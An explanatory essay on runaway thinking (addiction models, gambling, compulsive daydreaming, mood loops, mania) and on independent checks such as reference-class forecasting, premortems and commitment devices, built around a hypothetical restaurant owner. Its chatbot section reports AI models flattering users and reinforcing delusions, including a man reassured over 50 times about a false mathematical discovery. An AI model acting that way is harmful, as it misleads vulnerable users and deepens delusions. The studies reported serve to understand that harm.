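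This objection weakens the evidence but doesn't overturn it. The true rate of ruin could be several times higher than the one researchers observe, because some people drop out before they can be counted. But ruin still wouldn't be the usual outcome unless far more people dropped out than came back. Many of those who drop out have only moved house or lost interest.

A more serious objection is that the evidence comes from minds in familiar conditions. The inborn signals evolved among people who had no purified drugs and could seldom get unlimited amounts of anything they enjoyed. Evolution also favoured traits that left more descendants, whether or not they protected a person's values. Someone could abandon everything she cared about at thirty and still raise a large family. So the fact that the restraints usually work is a reason to expect them to work in conditions like those people have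 already tried them in, but a much weaker reason to expect them to work elsewhere.

Dana may have spent twenty years as an adult without her thinking ever coming close to ruining her, but for almost all of that time she slept normally and took no drug stronger than caffeine. Like her record of forecasts, those years are therefore little evidence of how she would think after losing sleep or taking a stronger drug.

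## How thinking does run away: addiction, mania and delusion

In the earlier example, Dana's expectation of the café rose towards 10 and levelled off there because each lunch surprised her less than the last. Addictive drugs may prevent this surprise from fading.

### A signal that expectation can't cancel

In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, added one term to the standard learning rule. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose registers as better than expected. Leaving out delays, Redish's rule is

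error = (reward − expectation + drug signal) or (drug signal), whichever is larger.

Suppose a dose gives a reward of 10, the drug signal is 2 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first error is 12, so the value the user has learned to put on the drug rises to 2.4. It passes 10 at the ninth dose. With an ordinary reward, learning would stop once the value reached 10, but here the error can't fall below 2, so the value keeps rising by at least 0.4 with each dose. After 100 doses it is about 47, although each dose still gives a reward of 10.

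The result depends on the words "whichever is larger", because Redish has to assume that no disappointment can cancel the drug's signal. If the drug simply added 2 to the error, the user's expectation would climb to 12 and stop, since a disappointment of 2 would then cancel the signal.

The signal can be small. In Redish's simulations it was a fortieth of the drug's ordinary reward, and the simulated user still came to choose the drug more often with experience. The user could still choose a large enough alternative, but the alternative had to keep growing. A rise in price also reduced drug use less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

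Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the body adapts to drugs. He also ran a version in which dopamine lost 1 per cent of its effect with each dose. With the figures above, the drug signal could then add no more than 40 in total, which would still outweigh most of what a person cares about.

### How the model fared

In Kamin's blocking experiments, rats learned nothing about a second cue because the first already predicted the outcome. Redish's model predicts that rats should learn about the second cue when the outcome is cocaine, because in the model cocaine always produces a positive error. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues taught rats that one cue predicted cocaine, then added another, and the first cue blocked learning about the second. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, concluded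 that Redish's prediction was wrong.

Nicotine gave a different result in an experiment with 134 rats. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* found blocking when the reward was food but not when it was nicotine. Rats that had already learned to associate a first cue with food made 59 per cent of their presses on the lever that produced the second cue, compared with 69 per cent for rats without that training. The nicotine groups did not differ significantly. This favours Redish, though failing to detect blocking is weaker evidence than detecting it.

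Direct measurements of dopamine also support part of the model. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reports that cocaine still produces dopamine surges in rats that have learned to expect it, whereas food does not. The surges from cocaine come late, last a long time and don't line up with particular events. That might explain why blocking can still occur with cocaine even though the drug keeps raising dopamine, since a late, long signal would teach a rat little about one brief cue.

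Dezfouli and colleagues changed the model so that the drug's value stays finite. In their version, repeated doses slowly raise the baseline against which the brain measures every reward. The drug's value rises, levels off and eventually declines, and blocking can occur. Ordinary pleasures also lose some of their force, which Redish's original model doesn't predict. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* describes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than other people. That fits a raised baseline better than a brain in which everything seems better than expected. But because the study compared people who were already addicted with others, it can't show whether the weak signals came before the addiction.

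So Redish was probably wrong that the value of cocaine rises forever, but may well have been right that drugs interfere with the correction that normally stops such a rise. This makes little difference for Dana, who could lose her house just as surely if the value levels off at 40 as if it never does.

### Wanting, working and failing to stop

Seventeen years later, Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, treated his original mechanism as one of several ways decision-making can fail. Researchers often recognise addiction by use that continues despite serious consequences, or despite the user's stated wish to stop. Continuing despite serious consequences proves little on its own, and Redish gives the counterexample of the poet Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing after Stalin had sent him to the gulag.

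A person can sincerely wish to stop and still carry on because of the way people discount delayed rewards. Redish gives a common formula, in which the present value of a reward is its size divided by (1 + *k* × delay). Suppose *k* is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 6, and going without it brings a benefit worth 10 two days later. Ten days beforehand, the present value of the cigarette is 0.55 and that of the benefit is 0.77, so the smoker plans to abstain. When the cigarette is available, its value is 6 and the benefit's is 3.3, so the smoker prefers to smoke. People with addictions tend to discount especially steeply.

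Wanting something can also become separate from enjoying it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that altering dopamine in rats changed how strongly the animals pursued a reward, but not the facial expressions that show pleasure. A person may therefore keep seeking a drug they no longer enjoy much.

How hard people work for something can also mislead them about how much they value it. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measured how hard rats would work for one more dose. When the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each dose, long enough for its stimulant effect to wear off, the rats worked far less for cocaine but as hard as before for sweet water. They had worked hard for cocaine partly because it made them energetic. Similarly, if Dana works sixteen hours a day on stimulants, she may take the hours as proof of how much the restaurant means to her, when they may be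 partly due to the drugs.

Gambling is hard to explain with any theory of addiction that requires a drug. *Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's model implies drugs have a unique power to create addiction, yet some people gamble until they lose their homes. Unpredictable wins keep producing positive surprises, but losses produce negative ones, and under the standard learning rule the two balance. According to *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, learning less from bad surprises than from good ones will make a person's expectations too optimistic wherever outcomes vary at random.

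A gambler who takes a bet with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 12 loses 1 on average. If his learning rate is 0.2 for wins and 0.1 for losses, his expectation settles around a gain of 2.7, even though he has seen every result. A restaurant with good Saturdays and bad Tuesdays could mislead Dana in the same way, even without stimulants.

### How often users become dependent

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler published the best-known figures in 1994, using a survey of more than 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later American survey of about 43,000 adults to project users' lifetime risk of dependence, and estimated how many dependent people eventually recover.

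| Drug | Users who had become dependent (Anthony and colleagues) | Projected lifetime risk for users (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Dependent people who eventually recover (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% | 84% |
| Heroin | 23% | – | – |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% | 91% |
| Other stimulants | 11% | – | – |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% | 97% |

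The recovery figures are better than most people would guess, partly because of who answers surveys. A household survey leaves out people who have died of an overdose and most of those in prison or living on the street. People also counted as recovered once they no longer met the criteria for dependence, even if they still used the drug.

Recovery can also take a long time. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered about five years after becoming dependent. For alcohol it took about 14 years, and for nicotine about 26. Dana could be among the 99 per cent who recover and still spend five years dependent, losing the restaurant and the house in that time.

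The figure of 11 per cent for other stimulants is the nearest to Dana's case. If her chance of recovering within five years were about the same as a cocaine user's, her risk of becoming dependent and staying so for more than five years would be 5 or 6 per cent. This is probably too low, because the survey counted anyone who had used such drugs without a prescription or beyond what a doctor advised, including people who tried them a few times, whereas Dana means to take them for every double shift. A doctor who prescribed the drugs and supervised her use could lower the risk.

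### The soldiers who came home

A study of Vietnam veterans provides striking evidence that addiction can reverse. In the early 1970s the sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 American soldiers who had left Vietnam in September 1971. Almost half had tried heroin or opium there, and about one in five had been addicted. Of the men who had been addicted, around half used heroin again after coming home, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years.

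Under Redish's original rule, men who had taken hundreds of doses of heroin should have valued it enormously. Some of them may well have still valued it that much, but their circumstances had changed. In Vietnam heroin was cheap, pure enough to smoke and available almost everywhere. At home it was expensive and usually meant a needle, and the men had jobs, families and no war. Redish's model allows a better alternative to win, and so does a rival view of addiction. Lewis (2011), in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*, reviews a book in which the psychologist Gene Heyman argues that addiction is a choice and not a disease. People who stop when their lives improve are responding to reasons, but the process by which they choose may still be faulty, as the smoker's changing preferences show.

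Dana can't expect the advantage the soldiers had, which was that they left behind nearly everything they associated with the drug. She would be taking stimulants in the restaurant that is supposed to become her life, and to stop, she would have to find another way to staff the evening shift.

### Addiction to thoughts alone

People may be able to become addicted to their own thoughts, without drugs or gambling. The nearest known case is compulsive daydreaming, which the psychologist Eli Somer described in six patients in 2002 and named maladaptive daydreaming. These people spend hours a day in elaborate stories with recurring characters. They know that the stories are imaginary, which distinguishes them from people with delusions. They find it hard to stop, and their work, studies and friendships suffer.

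Nirit Soffer-Dudek and Tal Theodor-Katz (2022) estimated that about 2.5 per cent of Israeli Jewish adults have compulsive daydreaming, with estimates of 5.5 to 8.5 per cent in student samples. Both figures rest mainly on questionnaires, so they depend on the score used as a cutoff. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists the condition, and some clinicians suspect it is a sign of conditions they can already diagnose. When Somer, Soffer-Dudek and Colin Ross interviewed 39 people with compulsive daydreaming, 77 per cent also met the criteria for attention deficit disorder, and most had several other diagnoses. But in a later study of adults with attention deficit disorder, only about one in five were compulsive daydreamers, so the two conditions don't seem to be the same.

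The ordinary learning rule can account for these cases without any signal like Redish's. An hour in an imaginary family may bring a lonely person real comfort. Suppose that comfort is worth 5, so the pull of the daydream settles at 5. If an evening with colleagues is worth 6, she will usually go. But after she has turned down enough invitations, her colleagues stop asking. Her best alternative is then worth 3, so she daydreams every evening, even though the daydream is still worth only 5.

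If this sketch is roughly right, the outside world failed to draw these people out of their heads as it usually does. Many compulsive daydreamers also pace, rock or listen to music while they imagine, so even here thought gets some help from the body. Dana's planning doesn't look much like this so far, because she wants to open the restaurant rather than go on imagining it.

### How a good mood can feed itself

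Mood can distort thinking by changing how rewarding an experience feels. A cheerful person may enjoy a good meal more, the extra enjoyment is a pleasant surprise, and pleasant surprises make people more cheerful. *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (Eldar and Niv, 2015) models this loop and tests one part of it.

In the model, mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, squeezed into a range from −1 to 1. It then alters how large each reward seems:

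perceived reward = actual reward × *f* raised to the power of the mood.

If *f* is 1, mood has no effect. If *f* is 1.2, a reward of 10 can seem as large as 12 in the best mood and as small as 8.3 in the worst. Someone in a rising mood therefore learns to expect more than 10. Once her expectation catches up with her inflated perception, the reward stops surprising her and her mood starts to sink. The same reward now seems smaller, and each disappointment lowers her mood further. Eventually she expects too little, ordinary rewards surprise her again, and the cycle restarts. In Eldar and Niv's simulations, someone who received exactly 10 every time had mood swings like these and never learned the true value.

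Expectations in this model stay within limits, unlike the value of a drug in Redish's original model. With *f* at 1.2, they can't go above 12. The model produces swings that resemble the episodes of mania and depression seen in bipolar disorder.

Eldar and Niv analysed data from 56 people who learned by trial and error which slot machines paid out most often. After the first game, each person won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and then played with new machines. At the end, they chose between machines that had paid equally often, some from before the wheel and some from after. Among people whose answers to a questionnaire suggested unstable moods, winners preferred the later machines and losers preferred the earlier ones. People with steadier moods showed no such bias. Brain scans of 25 participants showed a matching pattern in an area that responds to reward.

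The bias affected people's choices, but when Eldar and Niv asked how often each machine paid, the wheel had made no detectable difference to their answers.

The study is small, and its behavioural result was only just statistically significant in each of its two groups. It also tracked the effect of a single change in mood for less than an hour, whereas real episodes develop over weeks or months. Eldar and Niv say only studies that follow patients over time could show whether the loop drives bipolar disorder. Gregorová (2024) reviews similar theories of how mood and learning affect each other in adolescents, whose moods change a lot.

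In a later study, *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, people rated their happiness before and after playing a game at home. Winning cheered up people with bipolar disorder about as much as it did other people, although their moods were less stable overall. This suggests that an unstable mood needn't come from an exaggerated response to good news. It doesn't refute Eldar and Niv, whose experiment tested the other half of the loop, how mood affects the value of rewards.

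### Dana's three weeks of energy

Dana may simply be happy because she has had a good idea. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* argues that moods are useful when they last only until a person's expectations have caught up with a real change in her rewards. Three weeks of high spirits would make sense if Dana's luck had been improving all month, with a lender's offer one week and cheaper premises the next. But if all she has done since the first evening is plan, her mood has lasted longer than the good idea can explain.

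The slot-machine experiment suggests that her mood would tend to make her prefer ventures she discovered after the energy began, such as the restaurant, to equally good ones she already knew about. She might still give sensible odds of success if someone asked, so her forecasts could reassure the people around her even while her mood was distorting how much she valued each outcome.

Doctors look for other signs of mania. The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines a manic episode as at least a week of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy, lasting most of the day, nearly every day. The episode must be severe enough to disrupt the person's life or put her in hospital, and she must also have several other symptoms, such as inflated self-esteem, racing thoughts, less need for sleep, and reckless spending or investment. Hypomania is a milder form that can last as little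 as four days. In surveys of about 61,000 adults in 11 countries, Kathleen Merikangas and colleagues (2011) found that 1 per cent had at some time had one of the two main forms of bipolar disorder, and another 1.4 per cent had had a weaker version.

Dana's plan fits the item about investment, but so does the plan of anyone who remortgages to start a business. Sleep is more informative. An excited person who plans until two in the morning is usually tired the next day, whereas someone in a manic episode may sleep for four hours and feel rested. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 1,000 people with three weeks of unusual energy and a large new plan, 100 are manic or hypomanic. If 80 of those 100 feel rested on four hours' sleep, and so do 45 of the other 900, a person who feels rested has a 64 per cent chance of being manic or hypomanic, and one who doesn't has about a 2 per cent chance.

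If Dana is in the first group, the stimulants are a much worse idea than the dependence figures suggest. Lauren Moran and colleagues (2024) compared young adults admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis or mania with patients admitted for other psychiatric reasons. The odds of having taken prescription amphetamines in the past month were about 2.7 times as high among the patients with psychosis or mania, and for high doses they were more than five times as high. Some of these patients may have received amphetamines because early symptoms of their illness looked like poor attention, so the drug may not account for all of the difference. Dana would also be losing sleep, which can itself set off an episode in people prone to mania.

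The consequences of a manic episode, such as debts and resignations, often outlast it, which is why some people with bipolar disorder make arrangements while they are well. If Dana's mood returned to normal in two months, she would judge the restaurant soundly again, but she would already have borrowed 200,000 against her house.

### A partner who agrees

Other people usually slow down a runaway idea, if only by looking doubtful or changing the subject. A chatbot can discuss the same idea at any hour and for as long as its user likes. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. After asking it about pi, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet security and make him rich. He asked more than 50 times whether he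 was deluded, and the replies reassured him. He stopped believing the theory after describing it to another company's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

Brooks checked often, but he was asking a system that was responding to three weeks of his own enthusiasm. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the restaurant is a good plan, and asks an adviser who approves 90 of every 100 good plans and 30 of every 100 bad ones. Each approval triples the odds that the plan is good, provided it is an independent judgement, so five in a row would raise her confidence to 96 per cent. If the adviser approves of anything she seems keen on, the five approvals are no evidence that the plan is good, and her confidence should stay at 10 per cent.

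Besides approval, a chatbot can give people back their own reasoning in a more elaborate form. Dana might type that the restaurant would make her family more secure, and receive the same thought with four supporting arguments and a heading. When she pastes the best of them into her next question, her case becomes more polished without gaining any new information. A chatbot can also supply a hundred justifications in an evening, which gives someone like the buyer of the gold laptop far more to choose from.

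Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI chatbot models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more. The experiments involved ordinary quarrels and short exchanges, so they show that flattery can make people surer of themselves, but not that it can produce a delusion.

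Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) scripted 16 conversations in which a user's delusion builds up over 12 messages, and ran them on eight models. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or caution. The models did worse when the script only hinted at the delusion. The scripted users couldn't change their minds in response to the model's replies, and newer models may respond differently. The poorer results with hints still matter for someone like Dana, because a manic business plan can read much like a sound one.

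Being rational may not be enough to protect a person from false beliefs. Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot that favours replies she will agree with. She could still become confident of something false. Preventing the chatbot from making false statements helped, but not enough, because a selection of true facts can mislead. Warning her that the chatbot might be flattering her wasn't a complete remedy either. The simulation doesn't show how often real people go wrong in this way.

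There is little clinical evidence on that question. Søren Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose use seemed to have harmed them, most often by feeding delusions. Many patients will never have mentioned a chatbot to their doctors, so the true number is probably higher. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million users. But many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, and people who are becoming ill may turn to one because they can't sleep or have fallen out with their friends.

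Several of these causes can occur together in one person. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman, with no history of psychosis or mania, who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. She read in its replies that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep for a long time and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Doctors can't tell from one patient how much each of these contributed, but Dana's plan would expose her to two of them.

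The most detailed first-hand account of such a spiral is also the weakest evidence. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes how one of its two authors wrote a long set of instructions for a chatbot to help him manage his thinking. The instructions included a file about his values and emotional attachments, with rules telling the model to ignore that file during analysis. Within 48 hours he was handing decisions to the chatbot and answering friends' criticisms with text it had written. He has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and had been short of sleep, and Cheng and Song acknowledge that they can't rule out hypomania. One of the two people who noticed the change later became his co-author.

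The paper's technical argument doesn't depend on his health. A language model processes all the text in a conversation, so telling it to ignore a passage can't remove that passage's influence the way deleting it would. This argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the remaining influence is large.

He wrote at the time that he had "consciously chosen a rapid and irreversible process", and carried on. According to the paper, he could still reflect, but he used that ability to defend what he was doing. He stopped after someone interrupted him and he took a sedating drug to sleep, then went back to the system a day later for reasons he couldn't give. If the account is accurate, he could see that a line of thought was harming him and still didn't avoid it.

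A chatbot could help Dana with her plan, for example by checking the arithmetic of the loan. But if she types in an out-of-date rent, it may reply with a complete business plan whose monthly forecasts are all based on that figure. Unless she or the chatbot looks up the current rent, every later draft will contain the same mistake, and by the fifth she will have read the figure so often that it feels like something she has checked.

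## Checks that do not depend on the mind that made the plan

Dana can reread the rent figure in her plan five times without learning anything new about the rent. She would learn something by calling the landlord, because his answer doesn't depend on what she believes.

### Why repeating a check adds so little

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every 10,000 plans like Dana's would end in ruin, and that a check flags 70 per cent of the ruinous plans and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The check passes 60 ruinous plans and 8,820 sound ones, so about 0.7 per cent of the plans that pass would end in ruin, compared with 2 per cent of all the plans.

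If Dana checks again with the same assumptions and in the same frame of mind, she passes the same 60 bad plans. The risk stays at 0.7 per cent, though she will probably feel surer. A second check that is equally accurate, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, passes only 18 of those 60, along with 7,938 sound plans. This lowers the risk to about 0.2 per cent.

Someone in a manic episode might find fault with 10 per cent of ruinous plans and 10 per cent of sound ones. If a plan had a 2 per cent risk of being ruinous before she checked it, the risk is still 2 per cent after she approves it, even if she checks it ten times this way.

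Different people can also share a blind spot. Suppose 40 of the 200 ruinous plans depend on a wrong figure in the planner's spreadsheet, and every reviewer works from that spreadsheet. Reviewers flag these 40 no more often than they flag sound plans, but they catch 85 per cent of the other 160, so each reviewer still catches 70 per cent overall. Two reviewers now lower the risk only to 0.45 per cent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 0.4 per cent. Dana would gain more by confirming the rent than by showing her spreadsheet to a third friend.

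Checks also flag some sound plans. Two independent checks flag 19 per cent of sound plans between them, and five flag 41 per cent. Dana should therefore investigate a flagged plan, and give it up only if the investigation confirms the problem.

### Judging again in another mood

The easiest check is to wait. Dana writes down tonight what she expects the restaurant to earn and how likely it is to close within three years. After several ordinary nights' sleep, she answers the same questions without looking at her first answers, then compares the two sets.

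In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the first guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have. A second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much, because the delay made the person's errors more independent.

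The delay is useful only if Dana's state changes. Her energy has lasted three weeks, so she may well be in the same mood tomorrow. Judging the plan on a gloomy Sunday can mislead her too, because if she would reject any plan in that mood, rejecting this one is no evidence that it's bad. If her sleep doesn't return to normal, she should see a doctor before she judges the restaurant again.

### The record of similar plans

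People often believe that their own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77), but only 30 per cent finished by the date they had thought most likely.

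If Dana's building work overruns by the same proportion, it will take nearly twenty weeks instead of twelve. She would owe about two more months of rent and loan repayments before serving any customers. That proportion comes from theses, so she needs figures for restaurants.

The usual method is reference class forecasting. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a version in which the planner collects similar past projects, finds how widely their results varied, and compares the new project with them. H. G. Parsa and colleagues (2005) found that about 26 per cent of restaurants in Columbus, Ohio, closed or changed hands within a year, and about 60 per cent within three years. Tian Luo and Philip Stark later used records of 81,000 restaurants in the western United States and estimated that only 17 per cent of independent ones failed in their first year. These figures don't measure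 how many owners were ruined, since some sell at a profit and others go back to a salary. But after three years of repayments Dana would still owe about 185,000 of the 200,000, so she could well lose the house if the restaurant closed.

Remembering the record isn't enough. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due within one or two weeks. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. They were still too optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. Others also had to describe how this exercise could take as long as their usual work. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

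However, this second group's individual predictions were no more accurate. They were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students who had recalled nothing beforehand. Some had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset the optimists' errors. Dana can use the record to correct a general tendency towards optimism, but it may not help her much in judging her own restaurant.

Dana's memory of the record may also be wrong. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* discusses evidence that people underestimate how long future tasks will take partly because they misremember how long past ones took. In *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, 79 per cent of students agreed that they could remember how long they had worked on an assignment, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Dana can check her memory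 against dated emails and bank statements.

She can also defeat this check by choosing a flattering group for comparison. "Restaurants run by energetic people with a good concept" has no published failure rate, and she would decide who belongs in it. She should choose the group before she sees its failure rate. If she then wants to exclude herself from it, she should ask how many owners whose restaurants closed would have given the same reason.

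### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which people suppose that a plan has already failed and write down why. Dana could suppose that two years from now she has lost the house. She might write that the opening slipped by two months, that Tuesdays were empty, and that she borrowed more to reach the summer. She could then look for the earliest sign of each problem and ask what she could do if she saw it.

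The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people give longer and more concrete explanations for an event when they treat it as certain, though these explanations aren't necessarily correct. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. In a 2010 study, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem reduced confidence more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence would help someone who was overconfident, but the study didn't show that it was more accurate.

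A planner's imagined disasters can also be too mild. Buehler and colleagues asked the thesis students when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Fewer than half finished even by that date. Dana's imagined failure comes from the same mind as the plan, so she may leave out whatever she doesn't want to think about, such as the stimulants. Her sister should write her own imagined failure before reading Dana's.

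### Someone with nothing to gain

An adviser's approval is weak evidence for a plan if he would profit from it. An estate agent, for example, earns a commission when Dana signs the lease. Her lender does examine the plan, but he mainly needs to know that he will be repaid, and he might recover the money by selling the house that secures the loan. An accountant who charges a fixed fee or someone whose own restaurant closed has less reason to please her.

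Outsiders are more likely to mention what could go wrong with a plan. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when the people doing the computer exercise would finish. Between 34 and 59 per cent of these observers mentioned possible problems, depending on what information they had, compared with 10 per cent of the people doing the exercise. But the observers' predictions were too pessimistic by 1.7 days, and no more accurate overall than those of the people doing it.

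The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider, and claims that outsiders like this are often much more accurate than the planners. The observers in the experiment were students with no special experience, so the essay's claim and the experiment's result can both be right. Observers who saw only the other person's plans were slightly more optimistic than those who saw past completion times. Dana should therefore give her adviser the lease, the accounts and the loan terms, and get a forecast before she explains why the idea excites her.

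Better evidence on experienced advisers comes from Canada, where inventors can pay a small fee to have experts assess their ideas. Thomas Åstebro followed up the results and found that of 411 inventions given the lowest grade, five reached the market and none made money. The grade itself caused some of these failures, because about half of the inventors advised to stop did so. The rest carried on and, on average, doubled their losses before giving up.

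Good advice did not help those inventors because they had not decided beforehand what would change their minds. Before Dana meets the accountant, she can write down which answers would make her drop the restaurant. If she consults six people and remembers only the two who liked the idea, she is again picking the best-looking option, this time from their opinions.

### Starting small

Dana can also let customers judge the idea. Three months of weekends in a rented kitchen would show her whether strangers will pay for her food and how the work changes her. This costs more than a conversation, but customers are unlikely to make the same mistakes about the restaurant as she does.

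She needs to set a stopping rule before the first weekend. Suppose her idea is a bad one that would meet its sales target only one weekend in five. Over twelve weekends, it has a 93 per cent chance of meeting the target at least once, so if her rule were to carry on after any good weekend, she would almost always continue. If she instead required at least six good weekends out of the twelve, the bad idea would have only a 2 per cent chance of passing, while a good idea that meets the target four weekends in five would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that weekends are independent, which would not be true if a spell of bad weather affected several in a row.

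People find it hard to set such a rule after the results come in. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play executives deciding how to fund a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it more of the money in the next round than any other group did.

A trial tests only what it includes. Friends may fill Dana's tables for the first month, and weekend trade doesn't show how busy Tuesdays would be. Working twelve weekends while rested also wouldn't show how six months of double shifts would affect her. She could add some midweek evenings and leave her friends' meals out of the count, but she should not test the drug's effects on herself.

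### Binding oneself in advance

A stopping rule is useless if the person who set it ignores it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster described binding oneself as making one decision now to raise the chance of carrying out another later. On his account, the first decision must start a process in the outside world, and it must be easier to make than the later one would be without it. Ulysses met both conditions when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A private vow fails the first, because nothing outside the person enforces it.

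Economists have tested commitment contracts, in which people put up money that they lose if they miss a goal. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account and told them they would forfeit the money in it unless they passed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the smokers who received the offer, including those who turned it down, were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who received no offer. A surprise test after a year showed a similar difference.

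Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with rewards for stopping smoking among 2,538 people, mostly employees of an American company. Ninety per cent of those offered a reward scheme accepted it, but only 14 per cent accepted a scheme that required them to deposit $150 of their own money. After six months, 16 per cent of those offered rewards had stopped smoking, compared with 10 per cent of those offered deposits and 6 per cent of those given the usual help. Halpern's team estimated that deposits worked considerably better than rewards among people willing to accept either, so binding oneself seems to work well for the minority who will do it.

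It can also go wrong for that minority. Anett John offered bank customers in the Philippines a savings plan with a penalty they chose themselves. More than half of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty, apparently because many had chosen one too small to change their behaviour.

Dana would do better to remove an option than to attach a penalty to it. She could open a business account that needs her sister's signature for any payment over 2,000, and not send the mortgage application. If she prefers a penalty, it should be large enough to deter her even when she badly wants to keep the restaurant open.

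### Planning for a psychiatric crisis

Some people with bipolar disorder or psychosis have already seen their judgement fail, and can prepare for the next time with a joint crisis plan, which sets out the treatment they want in a crisis. The patient writes the plan with the clinical team and an independent facilitator (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010, *CRIMSON*).

Researchers have usually judged joint crisis plans by whether they reduce compulsory admission to hospital. In a 2004 trial of 160 patients by Claire Henderson and colleagues, 13 per cent of those with a plan had a compulsory admission or treatment order, compared with 27 per cent of the others. In CRIMSON, a later trial with 569 participants, the figures were 18 and 20 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some clinical teams in CRIMSON made little effort to write the plans with their patients, which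 may have weakened the effect. Henderson's large effect is also likely to be an overestimate, since small trials seldom lead to bigger ones unless their results are impressive.

*Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of crisis plan among Dutch outpatients, one written with a patient advocate and the other with a clinician. Neither reduced voluntary admissions or emergency visits. Court-ordered admissions occurred among 26 per cent of patients without a plan, 16 per cent of those who wrote one with an advocate and 10 per cent of those who wrote one with a clinician.

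A French trial got a clearer result. *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia* describes its design, in which trained peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, helped people who had been compulsorily admitted within the past year to write these plans. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues reported in 2022 that 27 per cent of the people offered this help were compulsorily admitted again within a year, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Together, the trials suggest that such plans probably help somewhat, and that help with writing them matters.

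None of these trials measured whether a plan saved anyone's house. A person could avoid hospital and still lose her savings, so the results are only indirect evidence about ruin.

### What the law in England and Wales allows

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult who is able to make the decision can refuse a specified treatment in advance. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the High Court had already confirmed that such a refusal remains binding after the person loses that ability. The refusal stops being valid if they withdraw it or do something clearly inconsistent with it. They can't use the Act to demand a treatment, so it offers no equivalent of Ulysses' order to his crew to keep him tied up however much he protests.

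An advance refusal is also much weaker if doctors detain the person under the Mental Health Act 1983, because they can then give most treatment for mental disorder without her consent, although electroconvulsive therapy has stronger safeguards. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) discusses Mr Justice Peel's ruling this year that the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who can't make their own, has no power to make treatment orders for a patient detained under the Act.

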